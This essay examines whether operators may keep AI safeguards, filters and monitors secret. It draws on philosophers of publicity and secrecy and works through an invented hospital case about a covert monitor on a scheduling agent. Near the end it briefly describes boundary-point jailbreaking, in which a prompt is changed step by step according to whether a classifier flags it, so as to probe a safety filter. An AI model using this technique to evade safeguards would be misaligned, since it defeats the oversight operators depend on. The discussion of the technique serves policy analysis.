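The company also processes personal data when it screens users' prompts. The GDPR requires a privacy notice that mentions this purpose. Users can also ask for a copy of their data, which might include a record that the filter flagged a prompt. Asking for this copy may be a European user's best chance of finding out what happened to her. But she would have to think to ask, and the company could withhold details that reveal how the filter works.

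The workplace rules do not entitle an employee who uses the model at work to be told about the safeguard, because it neither monitors her for her employer nor makes decisions about her job. Her employer may not know about it either.

If the company switched to a visible fallback, as Anthropic did, it would remove most of the consumer-law problem and tell users more than any other rule in the table requires.

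## When is secrecy justified, and how can it be limited?

Where the law doesn't settle whether an operator may keep a safeguard secret, the operator has to decide. Most of the philosophers discussed here, who usually have governments in mind, would let an organisation hide what it is doing in a particular case if it could openly defend the rule it is following. They disagree about how specific that rule has to be, and about whether the organisation must actually defend it in public or only imagine doing so.

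### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes this test as hypothetical, since one only imagines announcing the principle to a rational public. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this plan, the smaller states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the plan was unjust.

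The publicity test can show that a principle is wrong, but not that it is right. One reason, which Kant recognized, is that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. For example, the only large employer in a town could announce that it reads every message its staff write. This openness would not make the policy fair, because hardly anyone would be able to leave.

Kant added a second principle, that a maxim is in harmony with right if it needs publicity to succeed. This would favour safeguards that deter people, such as announced ticket inspections. But a protection racket also needs publicity, so the principle is unreliable on its own.

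The legal philosopher David Luban pointed out that the result of Kant's test depends on how one words the principle. Police who announce that they will raid a certain house on Tuesday will find it empty, but they lose nothing by announcing that they sometimes raid suspects' houses without warning. Kant did not say which wording to test. With a very specific wording, every surprise inspection fails the test, while with a very general one, such as "we take steps to keep our service safe", almost any safeguard passes.

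A sensible level of disclosure for safeguards would let people who had read the rule anticipate what the operator might do, though not necessarily when. This would also keep the secret shallow, in Pozen's sense.

Luban also suggested that when publicity would defeat a principle, this counts against the principle only if people have morally good grounds for the reaction that defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this suggestion sound. Suspects who flee an announced raid have no such grounds. Users had better grounds for objecting to Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard, because they could no longer tell an honest answer from a weakened one. A rival laboratory's annoyance at losing a useful tool would count for less.

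Some secrets pass the test even though the organisation will not admit that they exist. Under American freedom of information law, an agency can give a "Glomar response", which neither confirms nor denies that it holds a document, when a plain refusal would reveal the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this compatible with Kant's test if the public can debate the grounds for such responses and procedural checks apply to them. An AI company could similarly decline to say whether it is reviewing a particular account. It would have to give everyone the same reply, because if it told innocent customers that they were not under review, the others could infer from its silence that they were.

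### Sidgwick's case for secret exceptions

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, meaning he judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly.

Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. Either would be disastrous if everyone practised it, but people can safely agree that anyone may stay unmarried, because most will want to marry. If they agreed that anyone may lie when it seems useful, the feeling that restrains people from lying would fade. A few beneficial lies may therefore be right only while people don't know that such lies are permissible. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians should keep this opinion about secrecy fairly secret too.

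In the earlier invoice example, the employer reasons in much the same way when it hides an error-checking program from its clerk so that she stays careful.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it lets an enlightened few govern by rules they hide from everyone else. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick, arguing that if consequences decide what is right, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what one could not do or advocate openly. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. The clerk's employer would fail that requirement, because its rule works only while she doesn't know about it, so the employer can't justify its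 behaviour to her by citing the rule while the rule still works.

An operator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Sidgwick's argument applies only where secrecy is likely to last. Suppose that hiding the program prevents 15 more errors a month than disclosing it would, and that discovery would do as much harm as 200 errors, perhaps because staff would stop reporting problems. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery in any month is below 7.5%. A manager might keep the risk that low with one clerk, but probably not with a thousand.

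The figure of 200 is the weak point in this calculation, because the operator has to estimate it alone and has an interest in a low number.

### Bok and Thompson

#### Asking people who disagree

The philosopher Sissela Bok designed a procedure to correct for that sort of bias. People planning a lie find good reasons for it too easily, while people who have been lied to seldom accept any reason. In her book *Lying* (1978), Bok therefore looked for a standpoint between the two, according to Fullinwider's paraphrase in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*.

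Someone considering a lie first consults her own conscience. She asks whether a truthful alternative would work, what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect the general practice of telling the truth. She then asks friends and colleagues, and finally "persons of all allegiances", who differ from her in outlook and experience. The lie is justified only if a reasonable public would accept it. When she can't consult anyone, she has to imagine their replies.

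One of Bok's examples is a recruiter who invented unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees would react. She was proud of the method, but she might have been less proud if she had imagined another recruiter spreading a rumour about her on the day her boss was deciding whether to promote her.

Engineers who design a monitor can try the same exercise, but they have reason to ask people outside the team too. An engineer who trusts the security team may not mind being watched by it, even if a junior employee who has just complained about her manager might mind very much.

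Bok, as quoted in Lee's *Bok*, said that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. However, an operator can deceive people without saying anything false. Fullinwider describes a doctor who has seen early signs that a patient's test results will be bad, but cheerfully tells the patient, truthfully, that they will arrive tomorrow. A menu of AI models misleads in a similar way if the service can secretly override the user's choice, and it then needs the kind of defence that Bok required for a lie.

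*Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) lists three uses of secrecy that Bok recognised: deliberation, surprise and confidentiality. A company can use all three without permanently hiding a safeguard's existence. It can debate a new filter in private, run spot checks without warning, and protect the names of people the filter has flagged.

#### Debating the rule in public

The political scientist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens should be able to judge what their government does, but that they can't judge some policies because, as Chinen quotes him, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), he proposed that officials may keep a policy secret if the decision to allow that secrecy was made openly. For example, a parliament can debate when the police may tap phones and who must approve it, without discussing whose phones they are tapping.

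According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson thought citizens might well consent to such policies "if they had the opportunity". His approach gives them a version of that opportunity. An operator can easily persuade itself that a rational public would approve of its rule, but it can't control what people say in a real debate.

A public debate can still be poorly informed if nobody outside knows how officials have used the rule. Chinen, who writes about intelligence agencies, thinks democratic principles offer only rough guidance on when to allow secrets. He suggests asking officials hard questions, such as how much of the supposed secret is already common knowledge, and heavily discounting their case for secrecy if they can't answer. He also warns that secrecy lets a government leave citizens to bear the consequences of its mistakes without having to account for them.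 A silent AI filter can likewise leave users to bear the consequences of its mistakes without anyone having to account for them.

Thompson's solution fits companies less well than states, because customers and employees can't vote the management out. The nearest equivalents are a union agreement or a published policy that gives customers time to leave before it takes effect, but neither is much help to someone who can't afford to leave.

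### When is a hidden function a betrayal?

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that a person's relationship with a robot matters. The tests so far would treat a hidden camera in a vending machine much like one in an elderly man's companion robot. Danaher separates three kinds of deception by robots. A robot can mislead someone about the outside world, pretend to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. He thinks the last, which he calls hidden state deception, is the most worrying. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while recording her with a concealed camera.

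Danaher borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relationships. A thin relationship, such as that between a barista and a customer, carries few duties beyond the contract and basic morality. A thick one, such as friendship, rests on shared history and a sense of belonging, and brings duties of loyalty. Betrayal is whatever gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relationship meant. It usually involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

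On Danaher's account, a robot's hidden function is a betrayal if the robot has a thick relationship with its user and the deception undermines it. Danaher describes relationships with robot baristas and self-driving cars as thin, and those with robot friends and carers as thick, partly because companies sell them as friends and carers. A good enough purpose can justify concealment fairly easily in a thin relationship, but the duty of loyalty in a thick one is much harder to override.

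He also asks whose purposes the robot's signals serve. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano secretly wrote for him. Likewise, the owner of a friendly robot may confide in it without realizing that a marketing department shapes its signals.

A critic might object that nobody can have a real friendship with a machine, so there is nothing to betray. Danaher replies that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of a person's or a robot's feelings, so a user is entitled to treat a robot as a friend if it behaves like one consistently and in enough ways. This view is controversial, and Danaher thinks that people who reject it can't easily explain what is especially wrong with a treacherous robot. But they could instead blame the company for designing the robot to win the old man's trust and then using that trust against him, which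 is wrong even if the robot was never his friend.

Danaher's definition of deception requires a misleading signal, so it leaves out some undisclosed safeguards. An undisclosed kill switch is deceptive in his sense only if something about the product suggests that it doesn't have one. His argument is also weaker when the hidden function serves the user. If the companion robot secretly listened only for the sound of a fall, the old man might be annoyed to find out, but he would have less reason to think it had been working against him.

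Some professionals, such as lawyers, owe their clients loyalty even when they are not friends. Danaher suggests that robots in such roles, or the companies that control them, could take on the same duties. An AI service that gives legal advice would then owe its client more openness than one that recommends films.

### Six questions for an operator

An operator can turn these arguments into six questions about a particular safeguard:

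1. **From whom is it keeping the secret?** It should list everyone, including people who are not the safeguard's target, and consider what it owes each of them.
2. **Would the safeguard fail if they knew?** It should answer separately for the safeguard's existence, its rules, its technical details and each occasion on which it acts.
3. **Could they have agreed to the rule in advance?** Real agreement is better evidence than imagined agreement.
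4. **Who outside the operator knows?** That person should also be able to stop it.
5. **When does the secrecy end?** The answer should be a date, or an event that the operator can't postpone indefinitely.
6. **What happens to people it affects by mistake?** Someone has to find them, since they may not know that anything happened.

A poor answer to the second question is almost enough to rule out secrecy. If the safeguard would work just as well in the open, the operator has no need to keep it secret, however well it answers the other questions. Among those others, a good answer to one can partly make up for a poor answer to another. For example, a monitor that runs for three days needs less outside supervision than one that runs for a year.

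### An invented case: the hospital rota

In this invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule its 240 nurses. Nurses message the agent when they want to swap shifts or can't work, and they often explain why. Twice in six weeks, somebody has used a shared ward account to override the minimum staffing level, leaving a ward dangerously short of nurses at night. Sixty nurses on two wards can use the account. The head of security suspects tampering and adds a covert monitor that copies everything passing through the agent, including all the nurses' messages. Only she and the hospital's director know about it, and they have set no end date.

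#### Whom it is hidden from

The hospital wants to hide the monitor from one nurse but doesn't know which, so it hides it from all 240. Of these, 180 could not have used the account, so the hospital has no reason to record them and could remove them from the monitor that afternoon.

#### Whether it would fail if they knew

If the hospital announced the monitor, the culprit would probably stop, which would protect patients but leave her unidentified. The hospital therefore has to decide whether catching her is worth the risk of a third understaffed night. It could reduce that risk by having a manager check the rota by hand every evening while the monitor runs. Without such a check, it would be endangering patients in order to catch her.

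It could also give each nurse her own login, which would show who made the next override. But the culprit would notice the new login and might stop before anyone identified her.

To catch her, the hospital needs a record of overrides and the device each one came from. It doesn't need to know that one nurse is pregnant or that another is asking for Thursday off for an interview elsewhere. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep the override log secret, but no reason to secretly copy the messages.

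#### Whether the nurses could have agreed

The nurses have to work the understaffed shifts, so they might well have accepted a rule letting the hospital secretly log rota changes for a few weeks if it had evidence that somebody was endangering patients. They would hardly have accepted a rule letting security read whatever they write to the agent for as long as it likes. Because the hospital never proposed either rule, it can only guess what they would have accepted, and it should stay well within that guess.

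#### Who else knows

Nobody outside management knows about the monitor. The head of security chose the method, runs it and will judge whether it worked. The hospital could tell an outside auditor, or a union official who doesn't work on the two wards, and give that person the power to switch the monitor off.

#### When it ends

Without an end date, the monitor will probably stay in place after the tampering stops, because somebody can argue that the tampering might start again. The hospital could set a limit of four weeks and then disclose the monitor to every nurse it recorded, whether or not the hospital has found the culprit.

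#### What happens to innocent nurses

Suppose the 60 nurses make 500 changes to the rota in four weeks, and the program flags 2% of the harmless ones as suspicious. If the culprit tampers with the rota once and the program flags that too, about ten of the 11 flagged changes will be innocent. A manager who accused every flagged nurse would nearly always be accusing the wrong person. The hospital should look for other evidence before it confronts anyone, let nurses explain, and use the records only for this investigation.

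The monitor is therefore unjustified as the head of security designed it. A narrower version would be defensible if it logged only overrides on the two wards for four weeks, an outsider could stop it, and the nurses were told about it at the end. It would still have to comply with the law on monitoring staff, which can set stricter limits.

#### Facts that would change the answer

The table starts from the narrower version and changes one fact at a time.

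| If this were true | The hospital should | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The overrides came from outside, through a stolen password | Tell the nurses at once | They are not suspects, and they can report strange changes |
| The monitor could also reverse changes to the rota | Tell the nurse in charge of each shift | She has to know why a change has disappeared |
| There had been no incidents, only a rumour that some nurses exploit the system | Not monitor secretly | The nurses could hardly have agreed to secret monitoring without evidence of danger |
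| Somebody was altering drug doses as well as shifts | Lock the system immediately and investigate afterwards | Waiting for another attempt could kill a patient |
| The culprit was tricking the agent with false messages | Consider secretly recording messages on the two wards | A log of overrides would not show what she was doing |

In the last case, the answer would change again if the hospital had introduced the agent as a confidential place to talk about stress. Some nurses might have told it things they had told nobody else, and reading those messages would be close to what Danaher calls betrayal. The hospital would do better to stop the agent from acting on unverified messages, even if that meant never finding the culprit.

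### Ways to keep only part of a secret

#### Announcing the rule but not the instance

The hospital could write in its staff handbook that it may secretly log changes to the rota for up to four weeks if it suspects danger to patients. This is Thompson's approach on a small scale, and its drawbacks are small. A careful culprit would learn that monitoring is possible, though that might also deter her. Honest nurses might become more guarded about using the agent.

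The arrangement is likely to fail through vague wording. "We may monitor our systems for safety" would cover both the narrow log and the one that copied every message, which is a practical example of Luban's problem. The hospital could make the rule more informative by reporting each year how often it had used it. Monthly reports would be riskier, because the culprit could infer from a "1" in the month after an incident that the hospital was looking for her.

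Users can't learn from a published rule which of their answers an AI filter affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* includes a comment on the policy that Fable itself wrote at the author's request. Fable suggests a possible compromise in which verified legitimate users could see when the safeguard had acted on their requests. A university laboratory could then report false positives, while an anonymous attacker would learn nothing. But the company would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a small laboratory might wait months for approval. An attacker could also steal or buy a verified account.

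#### Telling a representative or an auditor

An operator can disclose its secret safeguards in full to one person who doesn't answer to its management. Airlines do something similar when they let a gatekeeper chosen by the pilots' union link flight data to a pilot's name. That person could be a union representative, who knows the workplace and has a reason to object on behalf of its staff, or an outside auditor, who may understand the software better and is less likely to be friends with the people under suspicion.

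Each additional person who knows the secret makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of revealing it during the four weeks, the chance of a leak is 6% with three people and 18% with ten. Knowing the secret is also hard on the representative, because she has to hide it from the colleagues who elected her, and they may blame her when it comes out.

This arrangement fails if the outsider can't or won't object. An auditor who depends on the hospital for next year's contract has a reason to approve whatever it proposes. A representative who hears about the monitor but can't stop it mainly gives management someone to share the blame. An operator can reduce both problems by letting staff help choose the outsider and by requiring her written consent before the monitor starts.

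#### Notifying people afterwards

Governments already delay some disclosures. When companies bid for a public contract, for example, officials may reveal the competing offers only after they have decided, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The hospital could likewise write to each recorded nurse afterward to explain what it had logged, why, and how to see her record.

Such letters will upset some people who would otherwise never have found out. They also reveal the method, so it will work less well next time. The most common failure is that the hospital keeps postponing the letter until the investigation ends, and never sends it. The hospital could prevent this by sending the letters automatically on a fixed date unless the outsider agrees to a delay.

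A delayed notice could also make an AI filter harder to probe. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique published by the UK's AI Security Institute that gradually changes a prompt according to whether a classifier flags each version. If a search like this needed 40 rounds, an attacker might finish in an afternoon with immediate notices but would need 40 weeks with weekly ones, unless the answers themselves revealed that the filter had acted.

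But delayed notice would also harm honest users. A programmer who learns on Friday that the service weakened Monday's answer may already have sent the code to a customer. Delayed notice is therefore more suitable for a monitor that only records than for a filter that changes what people receive.

#### Setting an expiry date

With an expiry date, the operator has to justify continuing, but the monitor may stop too soon. If the tampering happens at random, once every three weeks on average, a four-week monitor has a 74% chance of being on when it next happens, and an eight-week monitor has a 93% chance. The hospital would be recording innocent nurses for twice as long to gain 19 percentage points. It might reasonably choose either, but extending the monitor from eight weeks to a year would add very little.

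The outsider has to know the date so that she can enforce it, but the people being monitored shouldn't know it in advance, or the culprit could wait until then.

Expiry dates tend to fail because extensions become routine. If the monitoring program has found nothing after four weeks, the head of security can ask for more time, and she can do the same after eight. The hospital could require new evidence for each extension and have the program delete its records and switch itself off if nobody renews it.

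This approach doesn't suit every safeguard. A filter against biological weapons has to stay in place for as long as the danger lasts. The operator can still set a date to review the filter's secrecy separately from the need for the filter.

#### Pledging not to intervene in secret

Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that change or weaken a model's answers under certain conditions. The pledge would also specify how prominently companies must disclose the interventions they do use, so that they couldn't mention one only deep in a technical document. Employees who found their company breaking the pledge would have reasonable grounds to blow the whistle.

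A company that made the pledge could not use a secret filter while it finished a visible one. It might have to delay a release or accept more false positives in the meantime. If its model were suddenly and seriously misused, the company might regret the pledge.

The pledge's effect depends largely on the prominence standard. Anthropic had disclosed Fable's silent safeguard, so without that standard, a pledge against "undisclosed" interventions might not have ruled it out. Even with the standard, a company could apparently keep the pledge while silently weakening some answers, as long as it announced the practice on its front page. A stricter pledge would require a notice each time an answer was weakened.

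The proposal is also limited to interventions that alter answers, so it would not cover the hospital's monitor, which only records, or a kill switch that nobody has used.

If the pledge fails, it will most likely be because outsiders can't see a breach. A dishonest company could easily sign it, and only a few engineers might know about an intervention aimed at a handful of users. They would risk their careers by reporting it. Forethought admits that the protection would be "rather weak" and says that outside verification should probably follow. Until then, the pledge would mainly give a worried engineer a written promise to point to, which may be enough to make a manager hesitate before asking her to build such an intervention.
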